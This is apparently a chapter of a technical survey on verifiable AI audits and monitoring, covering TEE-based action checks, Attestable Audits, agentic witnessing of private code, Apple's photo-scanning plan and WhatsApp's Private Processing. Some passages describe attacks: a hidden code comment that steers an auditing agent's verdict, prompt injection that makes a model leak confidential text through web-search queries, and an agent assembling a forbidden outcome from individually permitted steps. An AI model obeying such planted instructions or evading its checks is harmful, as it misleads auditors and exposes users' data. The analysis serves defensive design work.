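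For the paralegal's email, the agent would first give the hub the details of the message and receive a random identifier for that one action. The firm's records system would sign a statement that Okafor's consent is on file, and the case-management system would sign another that Dr Lund is the firm's expert. Each statement would include the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent couldn't reuse last month's consent for another client. The hub would send the email only if both statements were valid and the rule allowed it. The hub always reaches the same decision from the same facts, unlike the language model that KNOX uses to apply privacy law.

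Salfeld-Nebgen has released a working demonstration but reports no measurements. The hub can confirm who signed a fact but not whether it is true, so if a clerk ticked "consent received" on the wrong file, the hub would accept the error. The organization also has to decide in advance which actions need evidence. An agent could still reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each satisfy the rules, for example by sending Dr Lund one permitted extract a day until he had the whole file.

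## Attestable Audits and Agentic Witnessing: audits run on agreed tests

A developer that hires someone to test its model usually won't hand over the *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can use the model without the developer. The auditor also has reasons to keep the test private. A developer that has the questions can train the model on the answers, and a test of weapons knowledge may be dangerous to publish. The public sees only the score that one of them announces. A law firm that chooses a model because of that score can't tell whether the auditor ran the test it described, or whether the tested model is the one now answering the firm's questions.

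### A fixed test on a hidden model

In *Attestable Audits*, four researchers at the University of Cambridge propose putting the model and the test into the same TEE, where neither owner can see the other's files. The auditor first agrees on the test with a regulator. It consists of a set of questions and a program that puts them to the model and marks the answers. The audit then goes like this:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a pair of keys and publishes an attestation that covers the public key.
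2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts the weights with a key that only this TEE can recover, and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test.
3. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area from which the test program can't interfere with the software around it.
4. The test program outputs a single overall score.
5. The TEE hashes the weights and the test, and signs an attestation that ties both hashes to the score.
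6. The score and the attestation go into a transparency log.

The paper's pseudocode signs the two hashes but not the score, which would let an operator attach a different score to a genuine signature. This is presumably a slip, since according to the text the attestation covers all three, but anyone reviewing a real system would want to check that the signature covers the score.

The developer never reads the test, so it relies on the sandbox and the output limit to protect the weights. A percentage score with one decimal place, for example, has 1,001 possible values and carries just under ten bits, so a malicious test program could leak almost nothing about the weights through it.

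The public gets only the test's hash, which anyone can use to confirm that two models took the same test, but not that the test was good. An auditor could label 500 easy geography questions "weapons knowledge" and still get a valid attestation. Someone therefore has to read the questions, and this design gives that job to the regulator.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its score varies a little from run to run. A developer might want to run the test ten times and publish only the best score. It would need a cooperative auditor to do this, because the auditor has to encrypt the test again for each new TEE. One remedy would be to record the hashes of the model and the test in the log before each run starts, so that an abandoned run would leave an entry with no result.

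### Checking that customers get the audited model

After the audit, the same design has the TEE that serves customers download the audit's entries from the log and include them in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the software hashes it and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the audited one. The law firm's software checks all this before it sends an encrypted prompt.

Each answer comes with another attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. If a model with an excellent safety score gives the firm a dangerous answer, the firm can show the regulator that attestation as evidence that the test missed something.

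This is much better evidence than a statistical test of a model's wording. But it protects only customers whose requests go to a TEE and whose software checks the attestation. The developer could serve the audited model to the law firm and a different one to everybody else. Any retraining also changes the hash, so even a small safety fix would require a new audit before customers could use it.

Attestable Audits allows one exception to the matching rule. TEE memory is limited, so the developer may submit a *quantized* copy of the model, in which each weight is rounded to take up less space. A TEE does the rounding and signs a statement, listing both models' hashes, that the quantized model came from the full one. The developer can then serve the full model to customers based on the quantized model's score.

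The signed statement proves where the small model came from, but not that it behaves like the model customers use. For example, rounding tends to make a model slightly worse at answering questions, so the small model could look safer than the one customers use on a test of dangerous knowledge.

### What the prototype measured

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They rounded its weights to 4 bits each and gave it 500 prompts from each of three *benchmarks* (standard tests). MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum asks for short summaries of documents, and ToxicChat contains real user messages, some written to provoke a toxic reply.

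| | Enclave, 4-bit weights | Ordinary CPU, 4-bit weights | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to the reference summaries on XSum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave barely affected the scores. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an MMLU score by about four points either way, so the gap between 51.4% and 52.6% is within the range of chance. The larger gap to the GPU comes from the rounding, from a limit on how much text the model could process at once, and partly from answers in a format the marking program couldn't read. On the questions where the program could read the answer, the model scored 57.4%. The toxicity results for the enclave and the GPU differ by one reply,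 12 against 13 out of 500, which is far too little to show whether rounding makes a model safer or more dangerous.

The main problem was speed. A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so writing 500 of them would take almost three hours in the enclave, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary CPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Writing all 500 summaries in the enclave would still cost only roughly a dollar, but this is a small model and a short test.

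Most of the extra cost comes from Nitro Enclaves having no GPU. The researchers expected a version on GPUs with built-in TEEs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, and KNOX has since run its agents' models on such a GPU. Models too large for one GPU are harder to run this way, because in 2025 the protection did not yet extend across several GPUs.

Everyone involved also has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave and runs the data centre. The researchers suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on whichever one they trust. This would make a false score harder to pass off but a leak more likely. The weights and the test would be in several TEEs, and an attacker would need to break only one to get them.

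### An auditor that decides what to read

Some questions have no fixed test. For example, a scientific journal may want to check whether a company's secret program does what the company's paper claims, but no single test program can check this for every paper. In April 2026, Rowstron, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposed using a language-model agent in a TEE instead. The agent may look through the private files, but it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

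The journal's own agent breaks the main question into smaller ones and chooses each based on the previous answer. The auditing agent answers them using three tools, which let it list the company's files, read one, or search them all. The company sets limits beforehand, for example 40 questions per session and 50 file requests per question. Each answer is one of four options, so it carries at most two bits, and a session of 40 questions can release at most 80 bits.

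Before the audit starts, the company hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. The agent hashes each file it receives and stops the audit if the result differs from the list. The company therefore can't replace an embarrassing file undetected after seeing what the agent is asking about.

The company and the agent also keep a hash chain like the one in KNOX. It starts from the file list and the signed document that sets the limits, and it grows with each request from the agent and each reply from the company. When the agent reaches a verdict, the company signs the chain's latest value together with the verdict, and the agent issues a signed certificate for the journal.

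The journal never learns the reasons for the verdict. The agent records them, along with everything it requested and received, in an encrypted log that only the company can open. The company could use the log to defend itself in court. This protects trade secrets, but it leaves the journal with only a "false" that it can't examine or challenge. A company that dislikes a verdict can also block the certificate by refusing to sign, although the journal would probably draw its own conclusion from that.

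A company could try to cheat by hiding an instruction in its code, such as a comment telling the model to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron accepts that the design can't prevent this, because an agent that refused to read suspicious files would be a poor auditor. He relies on deterrence instead, since the comment has to be in the files from the start and the company signs a chain that records the agent reading it.

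That deterrent is weaker than it sounds, because a signed hash proves what a file contained only if somebody still has the file, and a cheating company holds the file and could delete it. The journal can ask the agent to look for hidden instructions, which should catch clumsy attempts, but an instruction that can mislead the agent about the code might also mislead it about whether hidden instructions are present.

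The company also chooses which files to show. It could present one version of its code while its servers run another. A reproducible build could link the audited files to the software in use, if the company compiled those files and its servers then attested to the hash of the resulting build.

### Twenty-one projects and five questions

Rowstron tried the system on 21 computer science papers whose publicly available code he treated as private. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. The journal's agent sent between 23 and 54 questions per project. Seven of the projects needed more than 40, so a real audit would need a higher question limit than the one in the example above, or more than one session.

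To see whether the system was simply agreeing with everything, he repeated the audits after giving the journal's agent a randomly chosen wrong paper.

| Property | Verdicts with the right paper | After switching to a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| The code does what the paper describes | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | All no |
| There is good evidence that the code produced the paper's results | 19 yes, 2 no | All no |
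| The code seems complete, would compile and has been tested | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 verdicts changed |
| The code is of production or prototype quality | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 verdicts changed |
| All the cryptography is correct | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 verdicts changed |

The system did well on the first two properties. The StreamBox paper, for example, describes software that intercepts a particular memory function. The agent searched for the function's name, did not find it, and found that other parts were missing too. For a project called Sarathi-Serve, the agent reported that the experiment scripts were missing. They were missing from the copy it received, but the paper points readers to another branch of the code, so the project may include them.

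The results for the other three properties are much less reassuring. Those questions don't mention the paper, so changing it should not have affected the verdicts, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share below 20%, which is correct only if the first two properties are included. He found that most of the changed verdicts were borderline cases. Even so, a company with a borderline product would have a good chance of passing if it could keep repeating its audit.

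Nobody checked every verdict by hand, so the experiment has no overall accuracy figure. As a partial check, Rowstron gave Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, full access to the code. Gemini disputed 11 of the 105 verdicts, all on the last three properties. In three of the 14 projects marked as having faulty cryptography, it found no cryptography. It also found that StreamBox's source files were empty shells, although the auditing agent had called the project complete and tested. The auditing agent starts afresh with each question, so it couldn't draw on its earlier finding that most of StreamBox was missing.

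The other 94 verdicts aren't necessarily right. Gemini CLI could see the verdicts it was checking, and it ran on the same model as the auditor, so the two may make the same mistakes. An accidental test provides better evidence. While writing the paper, Rowstron described limits on the number of questions before he had programmed them. When he audited his own project, the system reported that the code only partly matched the paper and named the missing limits.

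No part of this prototype ran in a TEE. The test computer's processor didn't support one, so Rowstron simulated both the TEE and its attestation in software. The language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, ran on Google's servers, which received whatever parts of the files the agent sent them. This was harmless because the code was public, but a company with secret code would have to trust Google. Rowstron would let the company use its own account, so that any confidentiality agreement it already has would apply. The attestation still wouldn't show which model had answered. Proof-of-Guardrail had the same gap when its classifier ran on an outside host.

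Running a small open model inside the TEE would solve both problems, but the paper gives no results for that version. Its good verdicts come from a setup with weaker privacy. Rowstron also used two automated proof tools to search for sequences of messages that could forge a verdict or expose the files, and found none. The proofs cover the exchange of messages and assume the TEE works.

### What the parties can approve in advance

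With a fixed test, a regulator can read every question and every marking rule before the run. Anyone who later repeats the test on the same weights should get nearly the same score.

The parties can approve an agent's program, instructions, tools, limits and model, but not which files it will open or what it will accept as "good evidence", because the agent decides that during the audit. Two honest runs of the same approved agent can therefore reach different verdicts, as they did for more than a quarter of the answers on code quality, testing and cryptography.

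In the basic version, the company doesn't approve the questions. A journal that had promised to ask only about the paper could ask whether the code mentions a certain customer, and the company would find out only afterwards, from the log. Rowstron notes that the system could easily require the company's consent before each question. The company could then block questions it objected to, but it would also see what the auditor suspects.

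The agent can follow up on something unexpected, whereas a fixed test finds only what its writer thought to look for. An auditor could combine the two by letting the agent explore first and then turning its findings into fixed checks. For instance, a simple, repeatable text search can check the claim that StreamBox's code never mentions the memory function. The final certificate would then depend on that search rather than on a model's opinion, at least for findings that can be stated this exactly.

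### The audit laws of 2026

None of the new American audit rules requires proof of which procedure an auditor ran. Illinois is the only state so far to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, these audits begin in 2028, and the auditor's report must describe the method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, which makes the audit harder for others to check. California's law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register from 2029, file a standard operating procedure, sign a statement that each audit followed the law, and keep the supporting documents for ten years. The White House accord that six technology companies signed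 in September is voluntary, so it can't compel proof of the procedure either. An auditor in Illinois or California could still attach an attestation to a report, but a program in a TEE can't test much of what these laws cover, such as whether managers follow the company's safety rules.

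## Apple's 2021 photo-scanning plan: a watch list approved by several organisations

In Attestable Audits, a regulator reads the secret test on behalf of everyone who can't. On 5 August 2021, Apple proposed a similar arrangement for its users' photos. Software on each iPhone would compare photos with a list of known child sexual abuse images as the phone uploaded them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. The plan involved no language model, but it shared two problems with AI monitoring. Users could not see the rules, and the organisations that approved the rules might later agree to widen them.

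The list had to stay secret, because an offender with it could check which pictures would go unnoticed. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* explains that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity, gives companies fingerprints of the images in confidence. The companies may not legally store the images themselves. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review Apple published, Bellare agreed that users should not learn what the list contains.

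### Matching photos against a list nobody can read

The fingerprints are *perceptual hashes*, which are designed to stay the same when someone crops, resizes or converts a picture. An ordinary hash would change completely. Apple's version, NeuralHash, finds copies of particular pictures but can't recognise a new picture of the same kind.

The matching used a form of *private set intersection*, a method for finding what two secret collections have in common. Apple's variant reveals the overlap only if it is larger than a set threshold, as Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) explains.

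The method, slightly simplified, uses a number H(x) computed from the fingerprint x. Apple chooses a secret number α and stores H(x)^α on every phone for each fingerprint on the list. The arithmetic is chosen so that nobody without α can tell which fingerprint an entry came from. When the phone uploads a photo with fingerprint y, it looks up the entry P at the position for y and picks a random number β. It then sends Apple H(y)^β and a small file, called a *safety voucher*, locked with a key made from P^β.

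Apple raises the number it received to the power α, which gives H(y)^(αβ). This equals P^β only if P = H(y)^α, meaning the photo is on the list. Otherwise Apple gets the wrong key and can't decrypt the voucher. The phone doesn't have α, so it can't determine whether the photo matched.

Each matching voucher has a second lock inside and supplies one share of the key to that lock. The shares work like points on a curve. Two points are needed to determine a straight line, and a more complicated curve needs more, so Apple's servers can reconstruct the key only after collecting many shares. Apple planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the real matches below the threshold.

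Above the threshold, the servers could open only the matching vouchers. Each would contain a low-resolution copy of the photo. The servers would check the copies with a second perceptual hash, and then Apple's staff would look at them. If the staff saw child abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

### Two organisations and a published hash

Apple could not inspect the images behind the fingerprints, so its *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (2021) assumed that someone might add non-abuse images to the list, by mistake or under pressure. Apple would use only fingerprints supplied independently by at least two child-safety organisations operating under different governments. If American officials pressed NCMEC to add a photo of a leaked document, Apple would discard the fingerprint unless an organisation abroad had listed the same photo. The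 rule would also exclude fingerprints of genuine abuse images catalogued in only one country.

Apple would ship the list inside the operating system, which is the same worldwide, and publish the list's root hash for each version. Users could compare it with the hash shown in their phone's settings. This would expose a special list sent to one journalist, provided the phone calculated the hash correctly. Apple left that for security researchers to check. But the hash would not reveal what is on the list. It would also change with every legitimate update, so a new value would not indicate tampering.

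Outside auditors could also check, on Apple's premises, that Apple had built the list only from entries the organisations had in common. Each organisation would confirm which database it had sent, without handing over images or raw fingerprints. An auditor could therefore catch Apple adding an entry, but not two organisations submitting the same improper entry. Apple overstates the audit when it says that auditors could confirm its refusal to add other kinds of image, because they could confirm only that Apple had added nothing by itself.

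*Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) proposes that outsiders audit the contents of the list as well. It also proposes tying every search to the published root hash, so that a search against an altered list would fail. The paper treats the legal barriers to an outside audit as relatively easy to overcome. That may be optimistic, since NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally hold the images.

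### Do the error figures hold up?

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos, and three of them wrongly matched the list. To be safe, Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million. It chose the threshold of 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion at that rate. Apple describes its safety margin as two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate.

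The threshold easily makes up for the difference. Suppose each photo independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. In a library of n photos, the expected number of false matches is λ = n/1,000,000, and the chance of at least 30 is approximately

P(X ≥ 30) = Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k = 30, 31, 32 and so on.

This stays below one in a trillion until the library reaches about 5.8 million photos.

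Apple found no false matches in a second test, on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. That sample is too small to rule out a true rate of six in a million, six times Apple's worst case. Even at that rate, a threshold of 30 matches would meet Apple's target for a library of more than 900,000 such pictures.

The assumption of independence is weaker. People take bursts of nearly identical photos, and if one matches by accident, the others may too. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's own devices, also warns that attackers may be able to construct pictures that fool a perceptual hash. Someone could send a victim 30 such pictures, all innocent-looking. Apple relied on the second hash and the human reviewers to catch such cases.

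All these figures measure how often the software mistakes one picture for another. If somebody had put 30 photos of a protest on the list and a user had saved all 30, the software would have matched them correctly.

### Could the same system search for anything else?

Most critics accepted the cryptography and objected to building the system at all. The matching works the same way whatever the listed pictures show, so a government could use it to find everyone who had saved a banned cartoon. MacRumors' *Apple outlines security and privacy of CSAM detection system in new document* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and some security researchers feared that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. In *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*, the security specialist Schneier (2021) called the plan a backdoor.

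Apple replied that it would refuse any request to add images of anything other than child abuse to the list. It also said its reviewers would judge for themselves whether a flagged picture showed child abuse. A government that got a cartoon onto the list would receive no reports unless it could also make the reviewers flag cartoons.

The two-organisation rule protects well against someone outside Apple secretly adding fingerprints to the list, but poorly against a law that orders Apple to accept a government's fingerprints and report every match. Apple also writes the operating system, so an update could drop the rule or scan photos that never leave the phone. Researchers would have a fair chance of noticing, because the same update goes to everyone, but they couldn't stop it.

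The dated corrections to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* record that Apple postponed the system about a month after announcing it and later dropped it. In August 2023 Apple gave its reasons in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that was pressing it to scan iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves, and that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance and create a desire to search other encrypted messaging systems. Apple had come to agree with its critics. Because the system never went into service, its history doesn't show how well the safeguards would have resisted real pressure.

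### Proving something about a list without showing it

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, look for checks that the public could make. They divide criticism of such systems into distrust of the list and distrust of the software, and say that technology alone can't fully settle either. Their three protocols, which they describe as practical and compatible with existing matching systems, partly address both.

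| Protocol | What people learn | What stays secret | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by outside groups | The named groups approved this list | The entries | Whether the groups checked carefully, or were free to refuse |
| Absence of an item | A particular lawful picture is not on the list | The entries | Pictures that nobody asks about |
| Later notice | A user's photos matched wrongly | The rest of the list | Any harm done before the notice |

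Under Apple's plan, the public would have had to take an auditor's word that the organisations supplied the entries, whereas the approval protocol lets anyone check. The accompanying code, citp's *public-verification* (2021), is written for Apple's matching system and uses BLS signatures, which can combine several parties' signatures on the same file into one short signature. A phone could therefore refuse any list that lacked the approval of, say, two child-safety organisations and a civil-liberties group.

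A newspaper might fear that its photograph of a protest was on the list. With Apple's arithmetic, one way to prove that it wasn't is to publish H(y)^α for that photograph, with a zero-knowledge proof that α is the number Apple uses for matching. Anyone could then check that the result differs from the entry stored at the photograph's position, without learning anything about the other entries. The full matching protocol also includes a second random number, which forces Apple to use the same α throughout.

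Such a proof covers one fingerprint, so a heavily edited copy of the photograph could still be on the list. The service also can't answer every request, because an offender would learn from a refusal that a picture was listed. The protocol is therefore for content that is plainly lawful.

Apple's document does not provide for telling users that its staff had looked at their photos and found them innocent. Reviewers would only refer these false matches to Apple's engineers. Notifying the users later would give them grounds to complain and could expose a bad list that every approver had signed. If thousands of people learned that a reviewer had opened their protest photos by mistake, they would want to know why the photos had matched. This would work only if reviewers rejected such photos. If they had orders to report them, Apple would presumably not count the matches as false.

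*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes a Google design that opens the list to more inspection. Privileged auditors can rebuild the whole list that phones receive and check what is on it. The design uses ordinary hashes, which avoids false matches, but a person can escape detection by altering a single pixel of a listed picture.

### When the approvers agree to more

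Requiring several organisations to approve the list protects best when they are unlikely to yield to pressure together. If each of two organisations independently had a 5% chance of yielding in a given year, the chance of both yielding would be 0.25% (0.05²). If their governments passed the same law, the chance would be close to 5% again. Apple's rule treats two close allies as separate jurisdictions. Two allied governments could therefore agree to add terrorist propaganda to the list, and every check on who supplied the entries would still pass.

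A co-signature between an AI company and its customer has the same limit. The company can't add "trade union activity" to the search by itself, but the two signers can add it together if they both want to or if a court orders them to. The law firm is still better placed than an iPhone user, because it signs the policy that governs its own records. iPhone users would have had no part in approving Apple's list, and a child-safety charity has no particular reason to defend their privacy.

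The firm's staff and clients don't sign anything, however. A firm that wanted to know which paralegals were talking about a union might gladly sign. An AI company could also tell a reluctant firm to accept the wider policy or lose access to the model, and a firm that relied on the model every day would find it hard to refuse.

Widening the scope of a monitoring system would do more damage with a language model than with Apple's system. NeuralHash finds only copies of listed pictures, so a government looking for protesters would already need to have each photo. A language model told to look for union activity can find it in conversations that nobody has read.

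The parties can at least protect records that already exist. In Google's confidential analytics, each upload stays tied to the access policy it arrived with. If the law firm's conversations were encrypted this way, each under the exact policy in force that day, a new pair of signatures would not unlock old conversations. In Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, the company submits the stored logs together with a signed plan, so a plan signed today could apply to last year's conversations unless the software forbade it. Tying records to their original policy would not protect future conversations from a new policy, but if the firm had to announce the change first, its staff could decide what to type.

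## WhatsApp's Private Processing: what an attestation leaves out

Tying data to an approved policy protects the data only if the attestation reveals every change to the software that reads it. In 2025, auditors of *Private Processing*, the system behind some of WhatsApp's AI features, found several ways to change what a machine did without changing its measurement.

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the phones in a conversation can decrypt them, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, cannot. But a language model that can summarize a long group chat often has to run on a server, which needs the decrypted messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) announced a system in which the phone sends the messages to a TEE in Meta's cloud, which writes the summary, returns it encrypted and stores nothing. Meta also set itself a rule that any attempt to weaken this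 protection must either stop the system or become publicly visible.

Meta promises that its computers will do one announced job with the private text sent to Private Processing, and nothing else. A monitored party would want the same promise, though Private Processing isn't a monitoring system. It does contain something close to a monitor, since Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised 20 October 2026) mentions models that classify what users send. The system hides even the size of the traffic to these models, so that Meta can't guess their classifications.

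### What the phone checks

Suppose a lawyer at the firm leaves court, finds 60 unread messages in a group chat about a case, and asks WhatsApp for a summary.

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
2. It sends its request through a relay run by Fastly, an outside company, which removes the phone's internet address before passing the request to Meta.
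3. Meta picks a machine without knowing who is asking. The machine returns an attestation that includes a random number supplied by the phone.
4. The phone checks that the attestation comes from a genuine AMD processor with recent security patches. It also checks that Cloudflare, another outside company, has signed the hashes of the software, and that Meta hasn't withdrawn any of it.
5. If every check passes, the phone sends the messages through a channel that ends inside the TEE. Otherwise it sends nothing.

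The lawyer sees none of this. The WhatsApp app does the checking, and Meta writes the app, so the lawyer relies on one Meta program to check another. WhatsApp can also save a report containing the attestation, the signatures and the messages it sent, which an expert could examine later, but this option is off by default.

Cloudflare's log is simpler than the hash-tree logs described earlier. Nobody can recompute a root from it, so users depend on Cloudflare to list everything it signs. But Cloudflare numbers its signatures consecutively, so a saved report whose number is missing from the public list should expose a hidden entry.

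Meta releases its programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and their system prompts (standing instructions) private and logs only their hashes. If Meta changed the summary prompt, outsiders would see a new hash but couldn't tell whether Meta had corrected a spelling mistake or told the model to leave out criticism of Meta. The hash is still better evidence about the prompt than Google's confidential analytics gives, because Google's access policy doesn't cover the prompt.

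### Changes since launch

Meta has extended the system beyond summaries. On 13 May 2026 it launched Incognito Chat, which offers temporary, text-only conversations with Meta's AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta has also announced Side Chat, which will give users private help with a WhatsApp conversation without interrupting it.

Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, objects that these disappearing chats leave nothing to investigate if the AI gives someone harmful advice, according to Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026). For the same reason, an auditor can't search last month's conversations for misuse, so any monitoring has to run inside the TEE during the conversation.

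Some features can now search the web, which lets text out of the TEE. The model writes a search query from the user's request and the relevant conversation, and sends it unencrypted to Meta's servers, which pass it to a search company. The model can send up to five queries per request, each up to 100 characters long. Users can see the queries and switch the feature off.

Five hundred characters is enough for the most important sentence of a confidential letter. If a hidden instruction in a chat message made the model search for that sentence, the approved software would send it, and the attestation would still be valid. Meta gives prompt injection as one reason for the limit of five queries. Prompt injection can therefore expose data to outsiders when web search is on, and the white paper is wrong to say elsewhere that it can't because the features share no data with anyone else.

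The routing has also changed. In April 2025, Meta described a relay that hid users' internet addresses from the company. According to the October 2026 white paper, some features may send encrypted requests directly to a machine once the system has chosen it, which can reveal the user's address to Meta.

### What the auditors found

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the review, on which six consultants spent a total of 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025. They had access to the source code and the running machines, and they assumed that a dishonest Meta employee might attack the system from inside. They returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes.

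They confirmed the main claims. The system handled users' data only inside TEEs, they saw no sign that Meta could read or keep the data, and the app refused to connect to machines that showed evidence of tampering. They also reported 28 problems:

| | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
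| Left open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

A second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on its own audit, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings across the two audits, 21 of them from NCC Group, though some may describe the same flaw.

The most instructive problems came from inputs that the hardware had not measured. For example, an approved program might read a settings file containing the line "save copies: no". If the measurement covers the program but not the file, Meta could change "no" to "yes" without changing the attestation. Unmeasured startup arguments and files loaded later can have the same effect.

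Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes two gaps of this kind. The table also lists other weaknesses in how the system checked attestations.

| Gap | What could have gone wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The machine read some settings after the hardware had measured it | A setting could make it run unapproved code | Accept only settings in a strict format and reject known dangerous ones |
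| The host computer supplied an unmeasured description of the hardware | A false description could expose protected memory | Check the description at start-up, so that tampering changes the measurement |
| The app trusted the patch level that the firmware reported | Compromised old firmware could pass itself off as new | Compare the level with AMD's signed certificate |
| The attestation contained nothing fresh | Someone who broke into one machine could keep reusing its attestation | Include the phone's random number |
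| The app did not tie the attestation to Meta's own machines | Someone could use a genuine AMD chip that they had tampered with elsewhere | Publish a list of authorized chips |
| The machine did not check the GPU's attestation | The model could run on a GPU that nobody had verified | Check the GPU at start-up and shut down if the check fails |

Meta's fix leaves the settings unmeasured and filters them as hostile input. Measuring them would be safer, because a filter works only if its author has anticipated every harmful setting. But someone would then have to approve a new measurement after each legitimate change, which is inconvenient for a company that changes settings often. The auditors recommend either measuring an input or treating it as hostile. They also think Meta could have caught many of the flaws earlier by testing the system with bad inputs.

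Trail of Bits says Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but it also counts two of the eight high-severity problems as only partly fixed. Hess and colleagues name five of the eight as resolved, so the two partly fixed problems must be among the other three. Those three concern proving that a chip belongs to Meta, making the software reproducible and checking the GPU.

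Judging by the severity ratings in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the three low-severity problems left open were sensitive data in the phone's logs, the visible length of the model's answers, and a check on private files that could fail silently. The last matters because the private files include the prompts.

### Trust that remains after the fixes

Meta's software has no reproducible build, so researchers have to study the compiled programs. This is slow, and Meta releases a new version of the base system about once a week.

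Meta may also withhold a version from outside researchers, typically for up to 90 days, when it contains a security fix that another company hasn't yet announced. The base system expires within weeks, so a version could process people's messages and go out of use before any outside researcher had seen it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta have an independent reviewer examine such versions and publish the result. The October white paper doesn't mention this arrangement.

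A measurement taken at start-up also does not guarantee how the machine will behave an hour later. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the running operating system could replace programs or edit settings after the hardware finishes measuring. One remedy is to measure a small program that starts first, enforces a fixed configuration and adds its results to the attestation. Tinfoil, the company that hosts the Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring prototype, uses this approach.

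Meta blocks remote logins to the machines, loads the application only once after each start, and restarts the machines regularly. But engineers need to diagnose faults, so certain log messages and performance figures still leave the TEE. A filter in the measured software permits only approved types of message. Researchers can inspect the filter, but if an approved error message included a line from someone's chat, the attestation wouldn't reveal the leak. Trail of Bits did not review log filtering, which was still a proposal at the time, but NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization* (2025) included logging in its scope.

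Meta could also try to send one person's requests to a compromised machine. The relay and the anonymous credentials make this difficult by hiding whose request Meta is routing. Fastly also distributes the encryption settings, so that Meta can't identify a user by issuing a unique set. The auditors found three flaws that could have undone this anonymity, and Meta fixed all three. For requests that now travel directly, Meta relies on choosing machines at random from a large enough group and limiting retries, so that nobody can keep reconnecting a phone until it reaches a compromised machine.

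Random routing protects a chosen target better than it protects users in general. Suppose Meta had 1,000 machines and a dishonest employee controlled one of them undetected. Each request would have a 0.1% chance of reaching that machine, but someone who asked for three summaries a day would have about a 67% chance of reaching it at least once in a year (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵). The employee couldn't choose whose messages to read, although the messages might well reveal who had written them.

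A second machine without attestation is less of a problem here than in a data-centre inspection, because phones send nothing to a machine that lacks a valid attestation.

### Faults in the hardware

Every check so far assumes that the processor's reports are accurate. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes a TEE as separating whoever runs a chip (here, Meta) from whoever secures it (AMD). Gloria Z notes that anyone with the right AMD keys could therefore produce a valid attestation for software that had never run, without having a chip. Meta's white paper treats collusion with its hardware suppliers as out of scope.

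Researchers have also broken the protection without a manufacturer's help. By April 2026, according to Trail of Bits, they had published new physical attacks on AMD's TEEs and Intel's competing designs. These attacks require physical access to the machine, which the data centre's owner has but a remote attacker doesn't. AMD never designed its protection to stop advanced physical attacks, so a software update can't be expected to solve the problem.

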